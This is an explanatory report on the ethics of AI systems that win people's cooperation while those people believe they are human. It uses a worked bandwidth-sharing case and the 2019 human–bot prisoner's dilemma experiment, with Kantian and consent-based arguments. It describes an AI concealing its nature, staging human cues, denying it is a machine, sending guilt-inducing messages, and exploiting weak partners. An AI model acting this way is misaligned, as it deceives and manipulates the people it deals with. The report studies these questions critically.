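# The ethics of AI persuading people to cooperate while they believe it is human

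## The question, a worked case and the terms

People tend to cooperate less with a machine than with another person, even when the two behave alike. An AI system that people believe is human can therefore sometimes get cooperation that a labelled one would not, and sometimes everyone involved ends up better off, including the person with the false belief. Even then, does the false belief make the persuasion wrong? The debate draws on old arguments about lying, consent and paternalism, on more recent philosophical work on manipulation, and on experiments in which people play games, bargain and talk with machines.

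### The worked case

Ines rents a flat in a building where two accounts share each internet line. Every evening she chooses in an app whether to hold back, by putting off her big downloads, or take all the capacity she can get. The other account on her line, "User 14", makes the same choice at the same moment and can exchange short messages with her. User 14 is an AI system that the company running the network uses to send its own nightly backups. The company has not told Ines this, and she assumes that User 14 is a neighbour.

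Points can stand for how well each evening goes for each side. If both accounts hold back, the line works tolerably and each side gets 3. If one holds back while the other takes everything, the one that holds back gets 0 and the other gets 5. If both take everything, the line clogs and each gets 1. The table lists Ines's points first.

| | User 14 holds back | User 14 takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
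| **Ines holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ines takes all she can** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners who must each decide, separately, whether to confess. The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses the same four numbers. Holding back is cooperation and taking everything is defection. If User 14 holds back tonight, Ines gets 3 by holding back and 5 by taking everything. If User 14 takes everything, she gets 0 by holding back and 1 by taking everything. She gets more by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for User 14. So if both do the best they can for themselves, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. A social dilemma is any situation where each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate.

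The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires each player to know only their own payoffs. For a single evening, then, defecting earns Ines more points than cooperating, whether User 14 is a neighbour or a program.

Repetition changes this, because tonight's move can affect what the partner does tomorrow. Suppose User 14 plays "tit for tat", which means it cooperates on the first evening and then copies whatever Ines did the evening before. If she grabs the whole line once and then goes back to holding back, she gains 2 points tonight (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 tomorrow (0 instead of 3). If *p* is the probability that there is a tomorrow, she comes out ahead only if 2 is greater than 3*p*, which means *p* is below two-thirds. If she defects for good, she gains the same 2 points once but loses 2 on every later evening,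 so she comes out ahead only if she expects less than one more evening, which means *p* is below one-half. Game theorists call *p* the "shadow of the future". It is close to 1 for tenants who will share a line for months, so steady cooperation is the best reply to tit for tat. Over fifty evenings it earns each side 150 points, compared with 50 each from steady defection and 125 each from taking turns at grabbing the line.

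The reasoning would fail if the last evening were announced. Neither side would have any future cooperation to protect that evening, so both would defect. Knowing this, both would also defect the evening before, and so on back to the first evening. In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people mostly play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones until the final few rounds. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

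Holding back is sensible for Ines only if she expects User 14 to return the favour. Her false belief matters because she may expect that of a neighbour but not of a backup program. She may also care more about a neighbour's evening. The case follows an experiment reported in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019). People played at least fifty rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and bots won more cooperation from those who took them for human.

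Suppose Ines holds back because she thinks she is sharing the line with a neighbour, that User 14 reciprocates, and that both sides would have ended up grabbing if the account had been labelled as a machine. Ines and the company each get 3 an evening instead of 1, so both benefit relative to the baseline of mutual non-cooperation. Ines would do better still by exploiting a partner that never retaliated, and she would get nothing if a machine won her trust and then took the whole line. Her gain is an assumption of the case, and concealment does not guarantee it.

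Her mistake is easy to make. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave participants five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at once and asked which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. In a Finnish test, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. People in both tests were trying to tell the machine from the person, which Ines has no reason to do, and a few lines of text about bandwidth give her almost no evidence either way.

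### The terms

User 14 might write that both accounts do better if both hold back, and set out the points. This is persuasion, which *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines as influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. It is also rational persuasion, because User 14 gives the reasons openly and Ines can check them.

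A nudge, in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's original sense, predictably shifts behaviour by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or altering the incentives much. For example, the app could preselect "hold back" every evening and let Ines change it with one tap.

In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. If User 14 tells Ines that every other pair in the building holds back, and the company knows that most don't, the message deceives her even if its advice is good.

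Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from both rational persuasion and coercion, and sorts most theories of it into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. People usually mean the word as a criticism. A likely example would be a series of hurt-sounding messages after each evening on which Ines defects, meant to make her feel far guiltier than a slow download warrants. Jones and Bergen class deception as a kind of manipulation, which prejudges the case, because anyone who grants that the company deceives Ines about User 14 must then grant that it manipulates her. It is more useful to leave that question open and compare the theories.

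The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism fairly strictly, as interference that limits a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because whoever interferes believes it will benefit that person. The company's motive fits this definition if it leaves User 14 unlabelled purely to give Ines a better line, but not if it does so to get its backups through, even if Ines also benefits. It is also unclear whether silence limits her autonomy. The entry counts withholding information as a clear case of interference when the person has a right to that information, but it is disputed whether Ines has a right to know what User 14 is.

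Most of these definitions also refer to belief and intention, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have either. We don't need to settle that here, because the company knows User 14 is an AI and chose not to label it, so the definitions can apply to the company's beliefs and intentions.

### Three degrees of concealment

Ines can form or keep her false belief in different ways. In the simplest case, User 14 has a neutral name, sends only messages about the line, and never mentions what it is, and Ines assumes it is human. This report calls that kind of case silence, or passive concealment.

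In another version, the company gives the account a first name and a photograph, adds pauses as if someone were typing, and has it open with a remark about a long day at work. Google's telephone assistant Duplex, which booked restaurant tables in a synthetic voice, did something similar with its "ums" and "ahs". Much of this is deception without lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of a person who wears a wedding ring or a police uniform to mislead others without making a statement. The remark about work, however, is a false statement.

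Finally, Ines might sincerely ask whether she is talking to a person and be told yes. Carson lists conditions that make a statement a lie on every reasonable definition: it is false, the speaker believes it is false, the speaker means to deceive, and the setting carries an assurance of truth. A company that has set up User 14 to give this answer meets all four, so the denial is a lie on any of those definitions. This holds even though a machine delivers the words, since people can lie to one another through devices. If the system produced the answer without anyone intending it, who lied is debatable, but Ines still got a false answer. Denial and the staged humanity of the previous version are both active impersonation.

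Silence is harder to judge than a lie told for someone's benefit, because it is less clear that there is any deception to excuse. On the traditional definition a lie requires a statement, so the company has not lied to Ines. Whether it has deceived her depends on how deception is defined. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that one can deceive by omission, by allowing a person to continue in a false belief, as adults do when they leave a child's belief in Santa Claus alone. Narrower definitions require the deceiver to do something that produces or sustains the belief. Some philosophers add that withholding a truth from someone only keeps them in the dark. That description fits a tenant who had never formed a view about User 14 better than it fits Ines, who has a false view, although the company did not cause it.

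In some contexts, silence can also count as a statement. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, allows that not speaking may be lying if others can interpret it as a communication. In a 1987 California case, a court treated a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. If the building's rules required automated accounts to identify themselves, User 14's silence would come close to a claim to be human. The same would be true in a society where machines nearly always identified themselves, so the moral weight of silence depends partly on whether other machines disclose what they are.

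### Two questions and four positions

People tend to confuse two questions here. The first is whether anyone should steer Ines toward cooperation at all. The second is whether the AI's hidden identity changes the answer.

A person could object to the steering even if Ines knew User 14 was a machine, because its messages would still be designed to make her feel guilty. Her profit does not by itself justify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few if any defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. In favour of steering, a social dilemma always involves someone else. Encouraging Ines to hold back also protects the other user of the line, much as a charity's appeal serves people other than the donor, so not every objection to paternalism applies.

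We can isolate the part that identity plays by imagining that User 14 is a real neighbour who sends the same messages and makes the same moves. If Ines would still have the same complaint, it is about the steering. If she would not, it is about the machine, or about not knowing that it was one. This test works well for a message such as "we both do better if we both hold back", which is equally true from either sender. It works badly for "I felt let down last night", because that may be a plain report from the neighbour but is probably false from a backup program, and its influence on Ines depends on her taking it for a person's feeling. The questions of steering and identity can therefore be separated for arguments, but not for appeals to sympathy.

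There are four main positions on the question of identity. Beatrice Marchegiani, in an essay for the 2024 Oxford Uehiro Prize in Practical Ethics, argues that falsely believing one is talking to a human undermines a person's autonomy. On this view, which draws on consent and the case against paternalism, the company wrongs Ines even though she gains. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues raise the possibility of consent in advance, in which people accept a general policy of unlabelled machines before anyone knows which interactions it will cover, because asking for consent case by case would reveal the machine. Theories of manipulation can support a third position, that what matters is the method of influence, so an honest argument is acceptable and a guilt trip objectionable whether a neighbour or a machine sends it. The fourth position is that the harm falls on the other tenants, because people lose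 trust in one another once any stranger on the line might be a machine.

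## The experiment that set the problem

In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that a bot could win more cooperation than human players did, but only from people who thought it was human. In a commentary in the same journal, *We may not cooperate with friendly machines*, Rovatsos (2019) asked whether AI systems should ever be free to hide their nature and lie to us for our own benefit. That question only arises if the experiment's findings hold.

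### Four groups of players

The researchers recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran the games in five sessions between December 2017 and January 2018. Each person played at least fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a bot. The researchers told each player which kind of partner they had, but this information was false for about half of the players. The table gives the number of players in each group.

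| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was human** | 170 | 180 |
| **Partner was a bot** | 160 | 188 |

A simpler experiment would have compared honestly labelled bots with honestly labelled humans. Its result would have been hard to interpret, because the two groups would have differed both in how the partner played and in how people felt about the word "bot". If people strongly disliked bots, a skilful bot could have won only as much cooperation as a human, and it would have looked as if neither skill nor label mattered.

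The experiment varied both what the partner was and what participants were told it was, so the two effects can be separated. Within each column of the table, participants were told the same thing about their partner, so a difference in cooperation reflects how bots and humans actually play. Within each row, participants had the same kind of partner, so a difference starts with what they were told.

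### How the bot chose its moves

The bots ran an algorithm called S++. Crandall (2014) introduced it in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* because many learning algorithms need thousands of rounds to learn to play well, which is more than a human partner will play. Crandall measured success by "disappointment", the gap between what an algorithm earned and what it would have earned by sticking to its best available strategy throughout, allowing for how the partner would have responded.

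S++ does not build up its behaviour move by move. It chooses among ready-made strategies, roughly as follows:

1. Before the first round, it computes a set of strategies from the payoff table. Some hold to a pattern of play, such as mutual cooperation, and punish a partner who profits by breaking it. Others keep to a pattern without punishing, learn the best reply to whatever the partner has been doing, or secure the highest payoff that the partner cannot take away.
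2. It gives each strategy a "potential", which is the highest average payoff the strategy could reasonably be expected to bring.
3. It drops every strategy whose potential is below its "aspiration level", a number that stands for the payoff it currently expects per round. In the 2019 experiment this number started at 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation.
4. It follows one of the remaining strategies for some rounds. If the payoffs meet the aspiration level it carries on, and otherwise it starts trying others.
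5. It moves the aspiration level toward what it has just earned, and goes back to step 2.

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, give the formula for the last step. If *α* is the old aspiration level, *m* the number of rounds just played, *R* the average payoff in those rounds and *λ* a learning rate between 0 and 1, then

new aspiration level = *λ*<sup>*m*</sup> × *α* + (1 − *λ*<sup>*m*</sup>) × *R*.

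With *λ* at 0.99, the value Crandall used in 2014, ten rounds of mutual defection at 1 point each lower the aspiration level only from 3 to about 2.8. S++ therefore keeps using strategies aimed at mutual cooperation long after a bad start. If payoffs stay low, the level eventually falls far enough that S++ can also use strategies with lower target payoffs.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe the resulting play as rewarding cooperation, tentatively forgiving lapses and punishing prolonged defection, all of which follow from fairly mechanical rules. In the worked case with Ines, suppose that User 14 runs S++ and is following a punishing strategy built on mutual cooperation. As long as she holds back, so does User 14, and she gets 3 points an evening. One evening she takes the whole line and gets 5. User 14 now defects until her total since that evening is lower than it would have been had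 she kept holding back. If she goes straight back to holding back, this takes one evening, because she then has 5 points over two evenings instead of 6, and User 14 returns to cooperating. If she keeps grabbing, she has 6 points after two evenings, which is only level, and 7 after three, when holding back would have brought 9. So she never comes out ahead by defecting, but the punishment stops soon after it has cancelled her gain. If S++ is instead following one of the strategies that don't punish, she loses no points for a single lapse.

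S++ cooperates with people when doing so increases its own payoff, which does not make it benevolent. One of the strategies in its set quickly learns to defect every time against a partner who always cooperates, and Crandall and colleagues report that S++ exploits weaker opponents. A player who never retaliated could therefore do badly against it.

### What simple messages added

Before 2019, the group had tested S++ on people without telling them what it was. In *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues had 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, play four different games with a person, S++ and two other algorithms. The players did not know who or what they were playing, or that each game would end after 50 to 57 rounds. S++ earned about as much from people as people earned from one another.

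When Crandall and colleagues tested S++ with human partners across four games, the pairs reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. The researchers suspected that cooperation was low because the players could not talk to each other, so they built a version called S# (pronounced "S sharp") that could send and respond to messages.

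The messages were what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning that sending one did not directly change a player's payoff or commit the player to anything. Players picked them from a fixed list at the start of each round. S# generated its own from whichever strategy it was following, so it might propose that both sides cooperate, threaten to punish a defection, announce that the punishment had begun and later announce that it was over. The examples in Neuroscience News include "Sweet. We are getting rich!" and "You will pay for that!" S# also used its partner's proposals. If it rated a proposal good enough, it considered only strategies that fitted that proposal, and it gave less weight to partners who kept breaking their own proposals.

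In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, through an interface that hid their partner's identity. Exchanging messages doubled the proportion of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Players took S# for a human about as often as they took actual humans for humans, even though it sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise. S# usually carried out its proposals because they were based on its planned moves, whereas a sizable share of the human players broke some of their promises.

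This is evidence that a machine can raise cooperation a great deal by announcing its plans and keeping to them. S#'s partners did not know it was a machine, so the result does not show that an openly labelled machine could do the same. The 2019 experiment tested the label but used S++, which sent no messages, so neither study tested a machine that sent messages to people who knew what it was.

### The results

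Averaged over both labels, players in the 2019 experiment cooperated in 46% of their decisions with bots and 41% with humans. The gap arose mainly because cooperation between humans declined as the game went on, while players kept cooperating with bots at a fairly constant rate.

The label had a larger effect. People cooperated about ten percentage points less with a partner they believed to be a bot. If that drop was the same for both human and bot partners, the overall averages imply cooperation of roughly 51% with a bot passing as human, 46% with a human known to be human, 41% with a known bot, and 36% with a human whom players took for a bot. These four figures are reconstructions, but the order of the first three matches what the paper reports.

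In round 1, the researchers found no significant penalty for partners labelled bots rather than human, but the estimate was small and imprecise, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. In rounds 2 and 3 the penalty was significant, even after they controlled for how often the partner had cooperated so far. In round 2, the regression coefficient for the label was about half that for the partner's first move (0.47 and 0.98). People seem to have cooperated about equally with both kinds of partner at first and then been less willing to continue with those labelled bots, although a non-significant result in one round and a significant one in the next is fairly weak evidence of a real change.

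The researchers had hoped that players would notice how a known bot behaved and get over their distrust. Talal Rahwan, a senior author, told Scientific American in *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* that they did not: "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice." The statistics support him to the extent that the gap between the labels did not significantly narrow over fifty rounds. By the end, known bots received about as much cooperation as known humans, but only because cooperation between humans had fallen to the same level.

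Rahwan's explanation is too simple, though, because the algorithm did not behave identically under both labels. Players defected more against known bots, which lowered those bots' payoffs. Lower payoffs reduce S++'s aspiration level, which makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. By round 40, someone playing a known bot was therefore probably facing a less cooperative partner than someone playing a hidden one, and had more reason to defect. The gap over the whole game combines people's reaction to the label with the bot's reaction to their play. The results for rounds 2 and 3 are better evidence of how people reacted to the label itself, because they adjust for what the partner had already done.

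The experiment measured the extra cooperation much more directly than any benefit to the players who held a false belief about their partner. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that players who cooperated more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.58 for those paired with bots and 0.52 for those paired with humans. But a player with a cooperative partner will tend both to cooperate and to earn well, so the correlation cannot show that cooperating caused the higher earnings. It plausibly did, since S++ tends to respond to cooperation by cooperating.

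### An honest alternative that failed

The researchers also tested whether advice could overcome people's distrust of the bot. They recruited another 190 people, told them truthfully that they were playing a bot, and added that, according to the data, people do better when they treat the bot as if it were human. These players cooperated about as little as those who had known they were playing a bot and received no advice.

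This result matters morally because concealment is much easier to defend if honesty has been tried and doesn't work. But the attempt at honesty was one sentence, with no figures and no explanation of why treating the bot as human would benefit players. A player might reasonably have wondered who was offering the advice and who stood to profit from it. Players also weren't told how the bot would play. A player who heard that it would return cooperation, punish defection and then forgive might have behaved quite differently. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that future studies describe a bot's learning abilities and cooperative tendencies, and they conclude only that "simple debiasing" does not solve the problem.

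### Limits of the experiment

The researchers had to create false beliefs to study their effects, so they gave false information to 340 of the 698 players. Ethics boards at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi and at MIT oversaw the study. The researchers could not have asked each player's permission to tell that particular lie without ruining the test, and their idea of consent in advance responds to the same problem. The lies also affected other people. The 180 players who wrongly believed they were facing a bot cooperated less with their human partners, who probably earned less as a result.

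The paper introduces its subject as machines that "passively let people think" they are human, but in the experiment the researchers told 160 people outright that a bot was a human, which this report calls active impersonation. Every group was told something about its partner. The experiment therefore shows what happens once someone holds the false belief, but not how many people would form it if the machine and its operator kept quiet, as the company does with Ines.

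It is also unclear how firmly the players believed what they were told. After the game, the researchers asked them to recall it and excluded the ten who could not, along with their partners. But people can remember a statement and still doubt it, especially if they often take part in online experiments. Such doubts would have made the groups behave more alike, so the true penalty may have been larger than ten points.

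How players were assigned to groups is a little puzzling too. The main text says the assignment was random, but the accompanying checklist describes a rotation in which the first two people to sign up played each other and the third played a bot. A strict rotation would put twice as many people in human pairs as with bots, yet the groups were almost equal, at 350 and 348. Players could not choose their group under either procedure, so the discrepancy probably didn't distort the results much. Another 56 people dropped out or declined to take part, without giving reasons.

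The larger uncertainty is how far the findings extend beyond this setting. The players were online workers from two countries who all played one game and could not exchange messages with their partners. S++ predates chatbots built on language models, and players saw only its moves. Players who had known only crude machine partners had some reason to expect little from one. Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher at Umeå University who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that she would like to see the tradeoff tested outside this setup.

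Rahwan was similarly cautious in *Human bias burdens bots* (el-Showk, 2019), calling it an open question which applications have such a tradeoff at all. His paper gives an example where a label might help, since people may find it easier to give negative feedback to a bot when they needn't worry about its feelings. Later experiments, including some with language models, have produced different results from those of 2019.

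## The view that concealment wrongs people even when they gain

Even if concealment works as well as the 2019 experiment suggests, and Ines gets 3 points an evening instead of 1, an argument that goes back to Immanuel Kant implies that the company wrongs her. More recent philosophers have reached similar conclusions by asking what a person in her position has consented to. Another complaint is that the company is being paternalistic, since it has decided for her how she ought to treat a machine.

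### What a deceived person can't agree to

Kant notoriously held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that we may lie to the murderer, but she defends much of the reasoning that led Kant to his view. It starts from his principle that we must never treat people merely as means. Onora O'Neill's *Between consenting adults* (1985) is about the same principle, and both philosophers interpret it by asking what the other person could possibly agree to. As a list of premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

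1. If a person cannot possibly assent to what someone is doing with her, that person is using her merely as a means.
2. She can assent only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it.
3. Deception works only as long as she does not know about it.
4. So she cannot assent to a deception, and whoever deceives her uses her merely as a means.
5. This is wrong whatever the outcome, so it is wrong even if she gains.

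You cannot accept a promise that you know is false. Suppose a friend asks you for a loan and promises to repay it next week, and you know that the promise is false. You can still hand over the money, but then you are making a gift or pretending to accept the promise. In a similar example from Kahn, you can consent to hand over 20 dollars but not to the deceit, because a deceit that both sides have arranged is no longer a deceit.

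Korsgaard therefore thinks it doesn't matter whether the victim would have been happy with the result. If someone steals something you were going to give him, he has still stolen it. Similarly, Ines might have agreed to help the company with its backups, but she never got the chance to decide.

O'Neill rejects actual consent as the standard, so it is not enough that Ines freely taps "hold back" every evening. According to Ethics Summarily's *Between Consenting Adults* (2006), an outline of O'Neill's article, her reason is that people may consent to a plan without their consent covering its morally important features. She also denies that treating someone as a person is a matter of warmth. A customer and a salesperson can treat each other properly while remaining impersonal, and a charming seducer can be using someone. So a friendlier tone from User 14 would not help the company's case, and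 a labelled machine that sent only figures could treat Ines properly.

If User 14 says it is a neighbour, the argument applies directly. Silence is a harder case because it may not count as deception. But Korsgaard's test covers any action that depends for its nature and success on the other person's ignorance, so what matters is the company's plan. If the company leaves the label off because a label would reduce cooperation, its plan depends on Ines's ignorance and fails the test. If its engineers never thought about labels, the plan doesn't depend on her ignorance, even though she has the same false belief. A rough way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the company would mind if another tenant told Ines that User 14 is an AI.

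Korsgaard discusses a similar case, in which a philanthropist wants to give money to people who meet certain criteria and finds them by pretending to conduct a survey. His aim is generous, but Korsgaard thinks his method is underhanded, especially if he uses it because he assumes people would otherwise lie to him. We are not supposed to act on the assumption that others will behave badly. The company makes a similar assumption about its tenants, although the 2019 experiment gives it some evidence. The company also cannot use Korsgaard's exception for the murderer, which allows us to lie to resist someone else's deception, because Ines isn't deceiving anyone.

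Concealment also affects who is responsible for the outcome. On Korsgaard's account, someone who tells you the facts honestly is not responsible for what you then decide, whereas a liar takes the decision away from you and becomes responsible for the results, good or bad. If User 14 malfunctions one evening and Ines gets 0, the company can't say that she chose to take that risk.

The main difficulty is that the argument seems to rule out too much. Kahn reports an objection by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil that, on this reading of Kant, every act that depends on deception is wrong, including surprise parties. Korsgaard accepts much of this, and even says we should resist the temptation to embellish a story to get the reaction we want. A less strict Kantian could answer that people accept surprise parties as a custom, which is a kind of consent in advance. But Korsgaard also calls the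 philanthropist's case very trivial, and I think that is the right way to read the argument in everyday cases. It gives a good reason to think that Ines's extra points don't cancel her complaint, but very little idea of how serious the complaint is.

### Deal-breakers

The philosopher Tom Dougherty has a more selective view, on which it matters what Ines herself cares about. *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty, 2013) is mainly about people who lie to get someone into bed, but he means his account of consent to apply generally. In one of his main examples, Aisha wants to leave her Chihuahua in a friend's flat. She knows he loathes Chihuahuas, so she says it is a Great Dane, and he hands over the key. When he complains, she answers that he agreed to let in her dog. Dougherty thinks this is plainly a bad answer, because the friend agreed to let in a Great Dane and this dog isn't one.

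Dougherty holds that if one person gets another's agreement by hiding a "deal-breaker", the agreement is not valid consent. He explains this by saying that when we consent we waive a right, and that we waive only the rights we intend to waive. A deal-breaker is a feature that makes someone unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. A mere preference that things were otherwise is not enough. The person needn't have mentioned the feature or even thought of it, since someone who agrees to get a puppy has not agreed to get one with rabies. Nor do they need a good reason for objecting.

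Suppose that Ines would have refused to hold back for User 14 if she had known it was a machine. Tomas, who lives upstairs and shares his line with another of the company's unlabelled systems, would not have cared. On Dougherty's view, the other user's being a machine is a deal-breaker for Ines but not for Tomas, so hiding it can invalidate only her consent. On Korsgaard's view, the company treats them both as mere means if it relied on their ignorance. I find Dougherty's answer more natural for Tomas, who has lost very little. But the company did not know that he wouldn't care, and it would have treated him the same way if he had cared.

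Ines may not be consenting to anything in Dougherty's sense. His examples involve permission to do something that would otherwise violate a right, such as entering a flat. If each account has a right to half the line, the comparison works, because holding back is a bit like lending out some of her half. If neither account has a right to any particular share, Ines is just using less, and User 14 doesn't need her permission to use the rest.

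Marchegiani avoids this problem by arguing from autonomy instead of rights. One of her tests is whether a false belief breaks the connection between what a person does and what she is trying to do. It does if she wants to go to Oxford and boards a train to Cambridge by mistake, but not if she boards the right train and is only wrong about whether it continues to Manchester. Ines's false belief breaks the connection if she holds back out of consideration for a neighbour, because there is no neighbour, but not if she only wants a steady 3 points an evening.

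This also makes it harder to say what Ines's deal-breaker is. She might refuse to cooperate with machines because she expects them to take advantage of her. If she knew both that User 14 was a machine and that it reliably returned cooperation, she might cooperate after all. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, raise this as a general problem for Dougherty. They ask why it should matter that someone would refuse if they knew just one of the facts, when they would agree knowing nothing and would also agree knowing everything. Perhaps the best answer is that the company could have told Ines both facts and let her decide. The objection doesn't apply if she just doesn't want to give up her evening for a company's backups.

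### Does this condemn too many small deceptions?

In *Consent and Deception*, Jubb (2017) thinks Dougherty's view is far too strict. In one of his examples, a landlord will let a flat only to people who promise to sing in the shower every morning. A tenant who makes the promise with no intention of singing has lied about a deal-breaker, but Jubb doesn't think she has wronged the landlord, or at least not in the way she would by lying about whether she can pay the rent. In a more ordinary example, people hide their lack of religious belief from relatives who would stop inviting them if they knew, as plenty of people do. Jubb thinks this sort of concealment makes many valuable relationships possible, and that we should judge a deception by the interests at stake, such as the tenant's interest in privacy.

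Dougherty gives a partial reply. In another of his examples, Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement, and neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts the awkward conclusion that Courtney did not validly consent, but he says that Candace is fully excused because she couldn't reasonably have known. This reply covers innocent mistakes but not the case of the singing tenant, who knows what she is doing.

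Dougherty also considers the worry that such a strict view would deprive people of the mutual benefits of cooperation, because they often can't be sure what the other side has agreed to. He replies that people can usually talk to each other, that those who take reasonable care have an excuse, and that property law can protect those who act in good faith. None of these replies helps the company, because it knows what User 14 is and would lose Ines's cooperation by talking about it openly. But Dougherty thinks consent matters much more for our bodies than for our property, and internet capacity is much more like property, so his claim that deceptive sex is seriously wrong does not carry over to Ines's case.

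Bromwich and Millum agree with Dougherty that hiding a deal-breaker can invalidate consent, but they think his explanation is wrong. If consent fails whenever some unknown fact would have changed a person's mind, two people on a first date would need to spend an hour or so going through possible deal-breakers, and it would be hard to distinguish a violation from a decision that someone merely regrets. They suggest that deception invalidates consent when it gives one person illegitimate control over another's decision. Someone who collects 50 dollars for refugees but plans to keep it controls the donor's decision by giving false information that the collector has reason to think will be decisive. Candace has no such control over Courtney, because she knows no more about the skis than Courtney does.

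This explanation fits the company well, since it has reason to think that a label would change some tenants' decisions and it controls whether they see one. The explanation also matters for the claim that Ines ends up better off. Suppose she finds out in the spring, looks at her fifty good evenings and decides that she doesn't mind. Bromwich and Millum deny that later approval can make earlier consent valid, because the decision was still controlled when it was made. Ines may reasonably forgive the company or even thank it, but neither would mean that she had agreed.

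Other critics argue that not all deception about deal-breakers is equally serious. Neil Manson, in *How not to think about deceptive sex* (2017), holds that only strong deal-breakers invalidate consent. As Bromwich and Millum explain his view, a deal-breaker is weak if the person would have agreed despite it had things been slightly different. They reply that this is little comfort to someone who would in fact have refused. Schaber, in *In defense of the lenient view* (2021), accepts that deception about a deal-breaker may invalidate consent but argues that it is sometimes only a minor wrong. That seems right for the worked case. Ines can have a real complaint without having suffered a grave injustice, and her complaint would be more serious if she had been sharing secrets with User 14 instead of bandwidth.

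### When the company only keeps quiet

Most of these examples involve lies, but the company may not have lied. Dougherty's later survey, *Deception and Consent*, adopts one of the narrower definitions of deception, which excludes merely leaving an existing false belief in place. It distinguishes two ways of thinking about consent. "Awareness-first" theories begin with what a person must know to consent. If Ines doesn't know enough, her consent is no more valid if she made an innocent mistake than if she was misled, although the difference may affect how much we blame the company. "Duty-first" theories begin with what the other side owes her, so her mistake matters only if the company had a duty to prevent or correct it.

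In *Permissible Secrets*, Lazenby and Gabriel (2017) set out when one person has a duty to disclose information to another. They write about sexual relationships but expect their account to apply elsewhere. On their account, a person has a claim to information if it concerns a deal-breaker for her, the other person has no strong interest in keeping it private, the other person knows it or is to blame for not knowing it, and she has not given up her claim. In one of their examples, Ikuyo learns from a friend that Jean-Luc wrongly believes she is a Mormon and wouldn't sleep with her otherwise. She did nothing to cause his belief, and he never asks about it. Lazenby and Gabriel think she seriously wrongs him by saying nothing.

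Their account allows for privacy, so it does not require people to confess everything. One of their cases is Joseph, a mixed-race man in the United States in 1900 who passes as white and sleeps with a woman who would have refused him had she known. They argue that he does her no serious wrong, since honesty would expose him to violence and the loss of his job. This defence depends on how much of his life he would lose by telling the truth. User 14 is a backup program with no comparable life to protect, so the defence does not cover it, even if people's reluctance to cooperate with machines is a prejudice. The company would lose some cooperation by telling the truth, but its interest in that cooperation is commercial rather than private.

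So if machine identity is a deal-breaker for Ines, she probably has a claim to know about it. Tomas has no such claim, but the company should tell him too. Lazenby and Gabriel point out that when we don't know what someone's deal-breakers are, we have a derivative duty to disclose the likely ones, just as a married person should mention the marriage to a new partner who may not care. The company can't know in advance which tenants would mind dealing with a machine, and asking them would suggest that they are dealing with one.

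Lazenby and Gabriel also consider people who reject their own reactions. Someone with a phobia of spiders might recoil from her partner's spider tattoo but wish she didn't have the phobia. They don't think her partner goes against her will if he covers the tattoo with make-up. A tenant who instinctively distrusts machines but considers this silly might be in the same position. But the company would need to know that she considers it silly, and it can't infer this from its own opinion that the distrust is silly.

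### Deciding for her

That last mistake is close to paternalism. But under the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's strict definition, given earlier, a company that undermines Ines's autonomy by hiding the label acts paternalistically only if its sole motive is her good.

In practice the company also wants its backups to go through, so the definition doesn't cover its concealment. This is odd, because the company could then escape the charge of paternalism by adding a self-interested reason. One could avoid this by applying the definition to each reason separately. Suppose the company would stop concealing if Ines no longer benefited, even if concealment still helped its backups go through. Then the company's decision depends on her good, and the part of its justification that appeals to her good is paternalistic.

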